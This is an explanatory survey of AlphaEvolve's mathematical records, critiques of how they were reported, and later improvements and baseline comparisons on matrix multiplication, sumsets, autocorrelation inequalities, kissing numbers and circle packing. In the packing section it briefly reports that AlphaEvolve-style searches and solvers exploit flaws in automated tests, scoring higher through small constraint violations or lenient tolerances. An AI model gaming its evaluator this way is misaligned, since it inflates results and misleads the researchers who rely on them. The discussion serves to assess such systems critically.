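Novikov and colleagues wrote that getting below rank 49 in characteristic 0 had been an open problem for 56 years, and that AlphaEvolve was the first method to find a scheme of rank 48 for complex matrices. "Rank" counts only schemes that keep A factors and B factors in order, which excludes those of Winograd, Waksman and Rosowski. "Characteristic 0" excludes AlphaTensor's. Under these conditions, the claim holds against every result in the table except Kaporin's. A reader who overlooks them could easily conclude that 4×4 matrices had always needed 49 multiplications, which had been false for ordinary numbers since 1968.

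### Removing the complex numbers

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted the method's practical value in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). The method's weights include complex numbers, so it may have to multiply complex numbers even when both input matrices are real. Each complex multiplication takes three real ones. Davis therefore estimated that the method needs between 50 real multiplications for real matrices, if only one of the 48 products is complex, and 144, if all of them are.

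Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed this objection in the same month, June 2025. They used the fact that, for any invertible matrices U, V and W,

AB = U · (U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) · W⁻¹.

A program can apply a multiplication scheme to the two bracketed matrices and then undo the outer factors. Because U, V and W are fixed in advance, their entries merge into the scheme's weights, and the number of products stays the same. Each choice of the three matrices therefore turns one 48-product scheme into another.

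Dumas and colleagues illustrated the effect by putting the square root of −1 into U and applying the change to Strassen's method. The result is full of complex weights, although Strassen's original needs none. The complex weights in AlphaEvolve's scheme were also unnecessary, and Dumas and colleagues found three matrices that turn all its weights into rational numbers. The scheme can now multiply real matrices using 48 real multiplications. They also removed the complex weights from another AlphaEvolve method, which multiplies a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix with 63 multiplications, where the previous best was 66.

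Operation counts suggest that the gain in speed is small at best, although Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had "helped design faster matrix multiplication algorithms". A computer has to do additions as well as multiplications. If the recursion runs all the way down to single numbers, the rational scheme takes about 8.2n^2.792 operations in total, by the count that Dumas and colleagues give. Strassen's formulas, as written above, take about 7n^2.807, and a standard variant with 15 additions takes about 6n^2.807. The rational scheme therefore needs fewer operations than Strassen's own formulas only above roughly 38,000 rows, and fewer than the variant only above a billion rows. Real programs stop the recursion early, so these sizes are only a rough guide.

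The scheme has been more useful for accuracy. Fast methods usually accumulate more rounding error than the schoolbook method. Dumas and colleagues searched the versions that U, V and W can produce for one that keeps this error low. They prefer to measure a matrix's size by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By that measure, the new version's guaranteed error grows like n^2.335, compared with n^2.772 for Strassen's method. Strassen's guarantee is still slightly better if size is measured by the largest entry. On random matrices, the new version was almost always the more accurate of the two, though it needs somewhat more additions. Dumas and colleagues know of no other method faster than the schoolbook one that is as accurate.

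In August 2026 Epoch AI still listed finding a 47-multiplication scheme for complex matrices as an unsolved problem. It rated the problem "moderately interesting" and said few people believe 48 is the minimum. It also warned that someone might find a scheme with 47 just by using more computing power and learn nothing mathematical from it. Submissions must give exact coefficients, not floating-point numbers.

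### Small gains and missing failures

Davis had wider doubts about the importance of the results and what Google DeepMind had left out. Of the 13 mathematical problems on which Novikov and colleagues reported improvements, seven were in elementary geometry, five in analysis and one in combinatorics. Davis looked most closely at the 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. The previous record was 592 and the best proved upper limit is 868, so the extra sphere closes about 0.36% of the gap between them.

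The earlier record of 592 came from Mikhail Ganzhinov's 26-page theoretical study of highly symmetric arrangements, which covers the 11-dimensional case in one paragraph. Such work seemed to Davis more interesting and more likely to lead to further results than a single arrangement found by search. In the critique, Davis acknowledges not being a mathematician and leaves the verdict to specialists, but also concedes that much smaller gains have sometimes excited mathematicians.

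The complaint about missing information is stronger, because it doesn't depend on taste. Novikov and colleagues tried more than 50 mathematical problems but published the statements of only the 13 on which AlphaEvolve beat the record. In the online material, they said they had left out problems with matching results "to avoid clutter". A reader could not tell, for example, whether they had tried the kissing problem only in 11 dimensions or also in many others without success.

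AlphaEvolve's failure rate has no effect on the validity of the 593 spheres, but someone deciding whether to use it on a new problem needs to know how often it fails. Davis also asked how many hours people had spent, how many attempts they had made with different settings and how much computing they had used, for failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve has many optional settings, including the wording of prompts and the use of feedback from a language model, and Davis pointed out that outsiders could not tell how much adjustment a given result had needed.

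The later report by Georgiev and colleagues on 67 problems met the first of these requests by including the failures, which makes it a much better basis for judgement than a list of 13 successes. By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and did worse on 8.

The researchers chose the problems, which had to suit an automatic evaluator, so the share of improvements, about a third, is not a success rate for mathematics in general. A match with a known construction is also ambiguous, because no search could improve on a construction that is already the best possible, and a well-known one may have been in the language model's training data.

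The 23 improvements are also very unequal. The three-dimensional Kakeya sets are an improvement for infinitely many primes, while the sets with few sums and products lose their advantage as the prime grows. Georgiev and colleagues describe many of the hints they gave, but hours of work are harder to report, and the tally doesn't measure the human effort behind each result.

Some of the constructions led to further mathematics, which is better evidence of their importance. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians behind the 67-problem report, later wrote two papers prompted by AlphaEvolve's output, one about Nikodym sets in three or more dimensions and one about inequalities connected with Kakeya sets. In the Nikodym paper, Tao credits AlphaEvolve and Deep Think with the initial ideas, but the final proofs are human work. The constructions suggested general statements that Tao could prove, while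 a record that only improves a number gives mathematicians little to build on. Tao had helped choose AlphaEvolve's problems from the start, so his judgement of the results is that of an expert collaborator rather than an outsider.

### A lower matrix exponent

Davis had noted that the 48-multiplication method's exponent of 2.792 was far above the best theoretical methods' exponent of about 2.37. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the lowest exponent that any method can approach as the matrices grow. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*.

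In this case there was little doubt that the result was new, because Josh Alman, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Renfei Zhou, three of the six people who had set the previous record, co-wrote the paper, and few people could know the literature better. Their involvement also means that the paper is not an outside check of AlphaEvolve.

According to Dupont and colleagues, every improvement of the past 40 years has used the laser method. It starts from an algebraic object that is cheap to compute, takes a high power of it, and discards parts until what remains is a large collection of independent matrix products. A long list of probabilities determines which parts to keep. From that list one can calculate a number E, which reflects how many products survive, and a number M, which reflects how large they are. The earlier record-holders had proved that ω is at most Ω whenever

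E + M·Ω ≥ 2^(ℓ−1) · log₂(q + 2).

Here q and ℓ are whole numbers that fix the starting object and the depth of the recursion. Dupont and colleagues used q = 5 and ℓ = 4, so the right-hand side is 8 log₂ 7, or about 22.459. Any permissible list of probabilities gives a true bound, even if a weak one, so a search can produce a false bound only through numerical error.

The previous record used ℓ = 3, with about 25,000 parameters. Going to ℓ = 4 raises the number to nearly 7 million, and the researchers first had to rewrite the calculation to run in parallel on graphics processors. They then optimized the parameters by gradient descent, much as engineers train neural networks. This alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097.

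The researchers then used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the optimization program. Each version ran for about five hours on one GPU, starting from the best point its parent had found. The total improvement grew to about 0.000162, so AlphaEvolve's share was roughly 40%. Few papers on evolutionary search separate the search's contribution this clearly. The comparison does not show what the researchers could have achieved by spending the same effort improving the optimizer themselves.

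### How the exponent bound is certified

The search used floating-point arithmetic, so Dupont and colleagues certified its result in a separate step. They rounded the final parameters to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. Logarithms usually can't be written as fractions, so they replaced each one with a nearby fraction that could make the inequality harder to satisfy but never easier. If the inequality still holds after these replacements, the bound holds too.

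E depends on the largest possible entropy (a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is) among all distributions that share certain totals, and no formula gives this maximum exactly. The researchers therefore supplied a distribution y with the right totals and a set of multipliers that show how close its entropy is to the maximum. If the multipliers fit to within an error ε, the true maximum lies between the entropy of y and that entropy plus 2ε. Using the upper end of this range can only reduce E, which again makes the inequality harder to satisfy.

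When the paper appeared, the verification code and the solution were still being prepared for release, so readers could follow the argument but could not rerun the arithmetic. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) was published in October together with its full list of parameters and a checking program that needs only a standard installation of Python. Its bound is 2.37115924, slightly lower than AlphaEvolve's.

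Zadeh used symmetries to reduce the same optimization problem to 212,820 parameters. Zadeh then used a standard optimizer from the SciPy library, with a rescaling designed for this problem so that parameters with little weight still received useful adjustments. The result shows that a conventional optimizer could improve on the bound that AlphaEvolve had helped to reach, but this was not a controlled comparison, because Zadeh could build on the earlier paper.

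### How much the new exponent matters

Dupont and colleagues describe their gain as comparable to most improvements of the past 40 years. In Zadeh's list of records, five of the seven improvements made between 1990 and 2025 are larger and two are smaller. The gain is of purely theoretical interest. It lowers the exponent by 0.000162, which means about 0.2% fewer operations for matrices with a million rows, and no one would use these methods at that size because their hidden constant factors are enormous. Dupont and colleagues expected larger gains to need new mathematical ideas.

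Such an idea arrived within about two months. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, by starting from identities for multiplying polynomials instead of the laser method. This lowered the bound by about 28 times as much as all the progress since 1990 combined. An AI model produced this result too, but as a written proof rather than a high-scoring program. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October release, the proof is 13 pages long and has a Lean version.

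Outside mathematicians immediately began working on OpenAI's proof of the 9/4 bound. The original proof showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one. Shpilka (2026) supplied an algorithm before the end of October in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Three days later, Pass (2026) gave a self-contained construction in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* that uses only integer arithmetic, although its constants are still far too large for practical use. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) contains a proof that no combination of the ingredients in its version of the argument can give a better bound.

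On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page preprint with a claimed proof that the exponent cannot be below 9/4, which would make it exactly 9/4. A machine has checked only part of the proof, and outside mathematicians had not yet reviewed it when it was released. If the proof holds, the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2 is false, as Maier points out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The preprint also gives a lower bound for each matrix size. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), multiplying n×n matrices would take at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up. For 4×4 matrices that is only 12, so even a confirmed proof would not settle whether a scheme with 47 multiplications exists.

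## Later improvements on the same problems

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve's first mathematical results on 14 May 2025, and one of the new records was beaten eight days later. An AlphaEvolve construction is still valid after someone improves on it, but it is no longer the best known. A number that is at least 1.17 is also at least 1.15, so a better bound doesn't make the earlier one false. How quickly and easily the records were beaten is evidence about how hard they were to reach.

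### Sums and differences of sets

For two sets of whole numbers A and B, the sumset A + B contains every sum a + b, and the difference set A − B contains every difference a − b. The problem is how much larger the difference set can be when the sumset is not much larger than A. Fix a number K greater than 1. Then θ is the largest exponent for which there are sets A and B, with A as large as one likes, such that

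|A + B| ≤ K|A| and |A − B| ≥ c·|A + B|^θ.

The bars denote the number of elements in a set, and c is a positive constant that depends only on K. If we ignore c, an exponent of 1.173 means that the difference set can have about 11 million numbers when the sumset has a million.

In 2007 Gyarmati, Hennecart and Ruzsa proved that a single finite set U of non-negative whole numbers, including 0, is enough to give a lower bound:

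θ ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2·max(U) + 1).

The set U = {0, 1, 3} has six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven differences (the integers from −3 to 3), so θ is at least 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079.

This set is a small member of the family the three mathematicians used. They took all lists of m non-negative integers with a total of at most L, and turned each list into one integer by multiplying each entry by a weight for its position and adding the results. With m = 2 and L = 1, the lists are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights 1 and 3 turn them into 0, 1 and 3. Larger members of the family gave θ ≥ 1.14465. AlphaEvolve raised this lower bound to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 integers. The best known upper bound is 4/3.

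Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, noticed that the 2007 family uses larger integers than necessary. Its weights must be far enough apart that different sums never coincide, and since one entry can be as large as L, each weight has to be about 2L times the one before. But a typical entry is much smaller than L, because all m entries share that total. Gerbicz therefore capped every entry at a small number B and read the list as the digits of a number in base 2B + 1. Two entries add up to at most 2B, so adding two such numbers never causes a carry. With L = 64 and B = 5, each further position makes the integers 11 times larger instead of about 128 times. This reduces max(U) and therefore the denominator in the formula.

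Gerbicz tried L = 64 with every m up to 128 and every B up to 7. The search took less than a second on one processor core and gave a lower bound of 1.162997, better than AlphaEvolve's. The final result uses m = 81,411, L = 65,536 and B = 5. The resulting set has more than 10^43,546 elements, too many to list, but counting formulas give the exact sizes of its sumset and difference set. The difference set is about 10^14,671.3 times as large as the sumset, and 2·max(U) + 1 is about 10^84,780.8. Dividing the first exponent by the second and adding 1 gives θ ≥ 1.173050, and a check in exact integer arithmetic confirmed this in about 15 hours. Gerbicz's gain over AlphaEvolve is slightly larger than AlphaEvolve's gain over the 2007 bound.

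In *Sums and differences of sets* (June 2025), Zheng analyzed how this family behaves as the sets grow without limit, fixing B, making L a fixed multiple of m and letting m go to infinity. If each entry is a random number from 0 to B, the share of lists whose total stays below L is a probability, and a standard theorem about rare events gives the rate at which it shrinks. The size of the difference set is a sum of at most m + 1 terms, one for each possible number of positive entries. Zheng kept only one term. If that term is the largest, dropping the others reduces the sum by at most a factor of m + 1, which is negligible beside quantities that grow exponentially in m.

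All the logarithms in the bound are then proportional to m, so m cancels. A numerical search over the remaining parameters gives θ ≥ 1.173077, again with B = 5; B = 4 and B = 6 give slightly weaker bounds. Gerbicz had predicted that larger sets would add less than 0.0001, and the gain was 0.000027. Closing much more of the gap to 4/3 will need a different kind of set.

### A related problem with the answer 2

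Georgiev and colleagues also gave AlphaEvolve a problem about how much larger a set's sumset can be than its difference set, measured by log(|A + A|/|A|) divided by log(|A − A|/|A|). AlphaEvolve reached 1.1219, compared with a 1973 baseline of 1.0598. But *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets* (Lin and Li, 2026) reports that Penman and Wells had already reached 1.1259 in 2013, so AlphaEvolve's set, though valid, was not a record when it appeared.

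Later language-model searches reached 1.1449 by April 2026. In July, Lin and Li proved that the ratio can be made arbitrarily close to 2, the upper bound given by a classical inequality. They developed the construction with Hyra, a research agent from Tencent, and published a formal proof in Lean.

The searches had been far from the answer, partly because of the evaluator. In the search framework that Lin and Li started from, the evaluator scored a set by going through an explicit list of its elements, so memory and running time limited the size of the set. The smallest of Lin and Li's sets that is guaranteed to beat 1.1449 has more than 10^190 elements. They therefore let the agents propose constructions and supporting arguments in words, with another language model as judge, and then checked the proof themselves.

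### The second autocorrelation inequality

This problem, like the first autocorrelation inequality, concerns the self-convolution f∗f of a function f that is never negative. The score is

∫(f∗f)² / (max(f∗f) × ∫(f∗f)).

The score cannot exceed 1, and it is close to 1 only if f∗f is almost flat wherever f∗f is not close to zero. A constant function on an interval scores 2/3, and the two-step function with heights 2 and 1 scores 43/54, about 0.796. Any function's score is a lower bound on c, the smallest number that no score exceeds.

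In 2002 Martin and O'Bryant conjectured that c was about 0.8825. Matolcsi and Vinuesa disproved this in 2009 with a 20-step function that scores 0.88922. That remained the record until AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 with a 50-step function.

A month later, Boyer and Li (2025), in *An improved example for an autoconvolution inequality*, reached 0.9016 using a step function with 575 steps. They used gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts every height in the direction that raises the score. They published whole-number heights and a few lines of code for rechecking their function and the two earlier records.

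Jaech and Joseph (2025), in *Further Improvements to the Lower Bound for an Autoconvolution Inequality*, used a variant of the same technique. They started many functions from random heights, improved them in parallel, and regularly replaced the worst with new random ones. The search usually took less than ten minutes on one GPU and produced a 559-step function that scores 0.9265. They then divided the steps more finely and continued, reaching 0.94136 with 2,399 steps.

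More steps allow higher scores, so part of each gain may come from the added steps alone. Jaech and Joseph also ran their method with 50 steps, the same number as AlphaEvolve's first function, and scored 0.9033. AlphaEvolve's function scored 0.8962, well short of what a standard method could find with that many steps. The advantage did not extend to the first and third autocorrelation inequalities, where Jaech and Joseph's search became trapped early at a poor solution.

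AlphaEvolve regained the record in November 2025, when Georgiev and colleagues reported 0.961 with 50,000 steps. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a system that keeps training its language model on the problem it is solving, but it reached only 0.959. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), Georgiev and colleagues expected a larger search to do better, and several larger searches later did. At least eight further records followed between February and November 2026, but together they added less than 0.003.

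| Date | Source | Steps | Lower bound on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | Matolcsi and Vinuesa | 20 | 0.88922 |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 50 | 0.8962 |
| June 2025 | Boyer and Li | 575 | 0.9016 |
| August 2025 | Jaech and Joseph | 2,399 | 0.9414 |
| November 2025 | AlphaEvolve, in the 67-problem report | 50,000 | 0.9610 |
| 14 November 2026 | MLAI-Yonsei | | 0.9637 |

Later in November 2026, Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić (2026) proved in *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality* that c is exactly 1. The earlier bounds remain true but are no longer needed to estimate c.

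The proof treats the heights of the steps as the coefficients of a polynomial P. The values of f∗f at its corners are then the coefficients of P², so a long run of equal coefficients in P² makes a plateau in f∗f. The first building blocks are P₀ = 1, P₁ = (1 + z)/2 and P₂ = (3 + 2z + 3z²)/8. These satisfy P₀P₂ + P₁P₁ + P₂P₀ = 1 + z + z², which has three equal coefficients, and the same pattern gives runs of any length. The full construction produces an enormous number of such runs, too far apart to overlap and nearly all of almost the same height. As the plateaus get longer, their sloping sides matter less, and the score approaches 1.

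OpenAI's ChatGPT models found the argument in chats between June and November 2026. Crmarić and colleagues simplified it and verified the theorem in Lean. Their explicit function with a guaranteed score above 0.99 has more than 10^(10^26) steps, and they say numerical searches would probably not have found anything like it.

### Spheres in 11 dimensions

AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres went unbeaten for longer. On 19 March 2026, researchers at Together AI and Stanford University opened EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents with different owners work on the same open problems. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that agents there found an arrangement of 594 spheres and that further work extended it to 604.

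The agents had access to each other's best solutions, the evaluator's code and a discussion board. One agent found a new arrangement of 594 spheres with much smaller overlaps than earlier attempts. Another replaced the score with a sum of squares that was easier to minimize, and reduced the remaining error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then found that most inner products between the vectors were very close to whole numbers. Rounding them gave an exact arrangement, which the evaluator could certify. During this work, the researchers had to upgrade the evaluator from ordinary floating-point numbers to 80-digit arithmetic.

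The same technique quickly led to 600 spheres. All the arrangements from 594 to 600 shared 496 vectors, which suggested a hidden structure. A search over a wider class of exact coordinates then reached 604. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *A quaternionic construction behind 841-point kissing arrangement in ℝ¹²* (2026) both still gave 604 as the record in September 2026. The upper limit is 868, so 604 closes about 4% of the gap between that limit and the 592 spheres known before AlphaEvolve.

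### Matrix sizes and flip graphs

AlphaEvolve also set records for multiplying small matrices of other sizes. One of its main competitors is flip-graph search, which needs no language model. Write a multiplication scheme as a sum of terms a·b·c, one for each product, where a and b are the two weighted sums of entries and c gives the product's place in the answer. If two terms share the factor a, then

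a·b·c + a·b′·c′ = a·(b + b′)·c + a·b′·(c′ − c).

Replacing the left side with the right is called a flip. A flip keeps the number of multiplications the same unless c and c′ are equal, in which case the last term vanishes and the scheme needs one fewer. A computer can keep making random flips to look for such reductions. Every scheme along the way is correct, so the search doesn't rely on an evaluator with flaws it could exploit.

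Kauers and Moosbauer introduced the flip graph method and used it to beat AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices. Later versions improved the 5×5 record again and also improved the 6×6 record, according to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (2026). In October 2025, Kauers and Wood's *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* added moves that turn a scheme for one matrix size into a scheme for another, and reported better bounds for about thirty sizes. That total includes improvements over all earlier methods, so it is not a count of the AlphaEvolve records that were beaten.

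### General-purpose solvers on packing problems

Another of AlphaEvolve's problems is to pack 32 circles of any sizes into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 2.93794. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, reached 2.93957 with two standard optimization programs, SCIP and FICO Xpress, and wrote no search method of their own. They only had to state the problem, which requires each circle to stay inside the square and the centres of any two circles to be at least the sum of their radii apart. A typical run had a time limit of about four hours.

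Like AlphaEvolve, solvers can exploit flaws in a test. They accept small violations of each condition, and Berthold and colleagues observed that they tend to return solutions that score higher because of these violations. The researchers therefore tightened the conditions, adjusted the final radii with high-precision arithmetic, and required the packing to pass AlphaEvolve's published checking code with no tolerance. This floating-point check is not a proof, but the improvement of 0.0016 is so much larger than any rounding error that shrinking every circle very slightly would make the packing meet the conditions exactly and still keep the record.

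The solvers did not show that 2.93957 is the best possible. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so the sum of their radii cannot exceed √(32/π), or about 3.19. The true maximum could be anywhere between 2.93957 and that limit, which is less than 9% higher.

### Easy records or useful pointers

A record may fall within days because nobody had seriously tried to beat the one before it. This explanation fits the sums-and-differences problem very well. Anyone with a computer could have run Gerbicz's one-second search at any time since 2007, so AlphaEvolve's improvement on the old bound was poor evidence of unusual ability. Georgiev and colleagues largely agree. They write that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had spent the time to find, and that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of its improvements.

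The other explanation is that AlphaEvolve drew people's attention to problems where progress was possible. There is good evidence for this too. Gerbicz and Zheng both presented their papers as improvements on AlphaEvolve. Berthold and colleagues began with its circle packings and, encouraged by the results, took on a much larger project. EinsteinArena took its problems from AlphaEvolve's list. Georgiev and colleagues had hoped for this, and suggested that such systems could sort large numbers of problems into those worth further work and those where progress is difficult.

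The two explanations are compatible, but the evolutionary search deserves less credit under the second than it may seem to. Gerbicz built on the 2007 family and Jaech and Joseph started from random numbers, so they took at most the choice of problem from AlphaEvolve. A well-publicized list of neglected problems might have had the same effect. The later work on the second autocorrelation inequality drew more on the search itself, because agents on EinsteinArena refined earlier systems' 50,000-step functions, including AlphaEvolve's.

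Some records were stronger than others. The record for the kissing number in 11 dimensions had stood at 582 for about 40 years before Ganzhinov raised it to 592, and AlphaEvolve's 593 then stood for at least ten months. By May 2026, agents on EinsteinArena had improved 11 of the 15 problems that Bianchi and colleagues list, some only in the sixth or seventh digit. The largest gain, from 0.92129 to 0.99490 on a problem related to the prime number theorem, is little help in comparing AlphaEvolve with human mathematicians, because people already had much better solutions than AlphaEvolve's. The other four scores had not changed, including the one for 26 circles in a square. Those constructions may be the best possible, or a better method may improve them.

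## Re-running the search with open systems and simple baselines

A better construction shows that the old record could be beaten, but not whether evolutionary search was needed to set it. Testing that requires rerunning the search and comparing it with simpler ways of using the same language model. AlphaEvolve's code is closed, so most outsiders have run similar open systems on its problems instead.

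### Packing 26 circles

The most common test problem is to pack 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.63586. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open system from Sakana AI that reached 2.63598 after trying only 150 programs. *The FM Agent* (2025) and *EvoDuet* (2026) also report sums above AlphaEvolve's.

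| System | Sum of radii | Violation the test accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 | None |
| FM Agent | 2.63597400 | |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598328 | 10⁻⁷ |
| EvoDuet | 2.63598308 | None |

The differences are tiny, and the systems test for overlaps with different tolerances. *ThetaEvolve* reports that OpenEvolve's evaluator accepts violations of up to 10⁻⁶ and ShinkaEvolve's up to 10⁻⁷, while AlphaEvolve's accepts none.

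ShinkaEvolve would still lead AlphaEvolve under a test with no tolerance. If no two circles overlap by more than t and no circle crosses an edge by more than t, shrinking every radius by t removes all the violations and lowers the sum of the radii by 26t. For ShinkaEvolve's tolerance, that reduction is 0.0000026, and its lead is 0.00012, about 46 times as much. The lead would remain even with OpenEvolve's looser tolerance.

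ShinkaEvolve's lead over EvoDuet is 0.0000002, which could easily come from the tolerance. EvoDuet's program shrinks its circles until every condition holds strictly, and its packing passed a separate rerun of the overlap test. The two systems may well have found the same packing.

The evolved programs rely on standard numerical methods. Once the 26 centres are fixed, finding the best radii is a linear program, which ordinary software solves quickly and exactly. EvoDuet's program solves for the radii this way, then adjusts centres and radii together with SLSQP, a standard optimization routine. ShinkaEvolve's best program combines SLSQP with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to avoid getting stuck.

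The open systems also had help that the original record-setters lacked, so reaching the known record was easier than setting it. OpenEvolve's prompt for the problem, reproduced in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), gives AlphaEvolve's 2.635 as the figure to beat and suggests hexagonal patterns and layers of circles. *CodeEvolve* (2025) lists its best prompt, which recommends several families of algorithms that can finish within 60 seconds.

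However, OpenEvolve reached only 2.541 on the circle-packing problem when Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal ran it for 300 rounds with two OpenAI models. It also failed to complete three of the nine AlphaEvolve problems they tried, and it often crashed with Gemini models. They did not match its models or budget to those of the other systems they tested, so these results are evidence that OpenEvolve is unreliable, but they don't rank it fairly against those systems.

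Records for larger packings have been easier to beat. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for between 101 and 114 circles, which a minimal open program found for $28. Packomania, a database of the best known packings, accepted them after independent verification. According to the paper's analysis, an automatic stopping rule would have halved the cost with negligible loss in the quality of the results.

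### Two baselines without selection

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there, and the system's lead developer helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs. These ties mean the study is not fully independent of ShinkaEvolve, but they also make it less likely that the researchers ran the system badly.

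One baseline, independent sampling, sends the language model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The other, conditioned sampling, generates programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt includes three programs from the previous batch and their scores. The method picks these three at random, regardless of score, from the programs that ran successfully. It starts from scratch after every ten batches and generates up to 1,200 programs in total.

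Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, compared with about $12 for ShinkaEvolve's original circle-packing run. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended months before Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, so they could not have memorized its results. The baselines used only the Pro model, while ShinkaEvolve also used two cheaper ones. The researchers gave every method the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge. They adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive when run with the defaults.

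| Problem (better direction) | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.510 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
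| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
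| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

The "best before AlphaEvolve" column contains the figures that Novikov and colleagues gave, at least one of which was out of date. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied it on two. Conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied it on two, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's original result on four.

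These tallies are better evidence about ShinkaEvolve's advantage over simple methods than about AlphaEvolve's. On four problems, none of the three methods reached even the record that stood before AlphaEvolve. The clearest case is the kissing problem, where the baselines placed only 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve only 402, so the baselines' lead over ShinkaEvolve doesn't show that they could have found AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues observe that language models tend to write out an arrangement directly instead of extending a known construction.

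The study also ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, so a lucky or unlucky run could change the tally. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary systems over many runs and found that, on one task, the system that looked worst with one run was the best with forty.

A $20 budget may also be too small to reveal the advantages of evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but probably much higher. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets, and point to a later study of AI-driven proof search in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But finding proofs is a different task from finding constructions, and nobody has repeated the nine-problem comparison with budgets that large.

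The same researchers found similar results outside mathematics. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems from optimization contests, with 50 programs per method. The researchers also had the methods design programs that call a language model several times to answer competition mathematics questions. The winning designs scored more than ten percentage points lower on new questions. Part of the drop came from chance, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. After ten re-evaluations, the designs from ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were about equally good. Asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer did at least as well as either.

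### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt contains the best known sum, advice to vary the circles' sizes and place some at the corners and edges, and the names of two optimization methods, linear programming and SLSQP. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs. When Gideoni and colleagues replaced it with a prompt containing almost no expert knowledge and kept all other settings the same, only one of three runs succeeded.

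With only six runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with hints would be among those four with a probability of one in five. But the result fits what Georgiev and colleagues saw when they told AlphaEvolve how small a Nikodym set could be.

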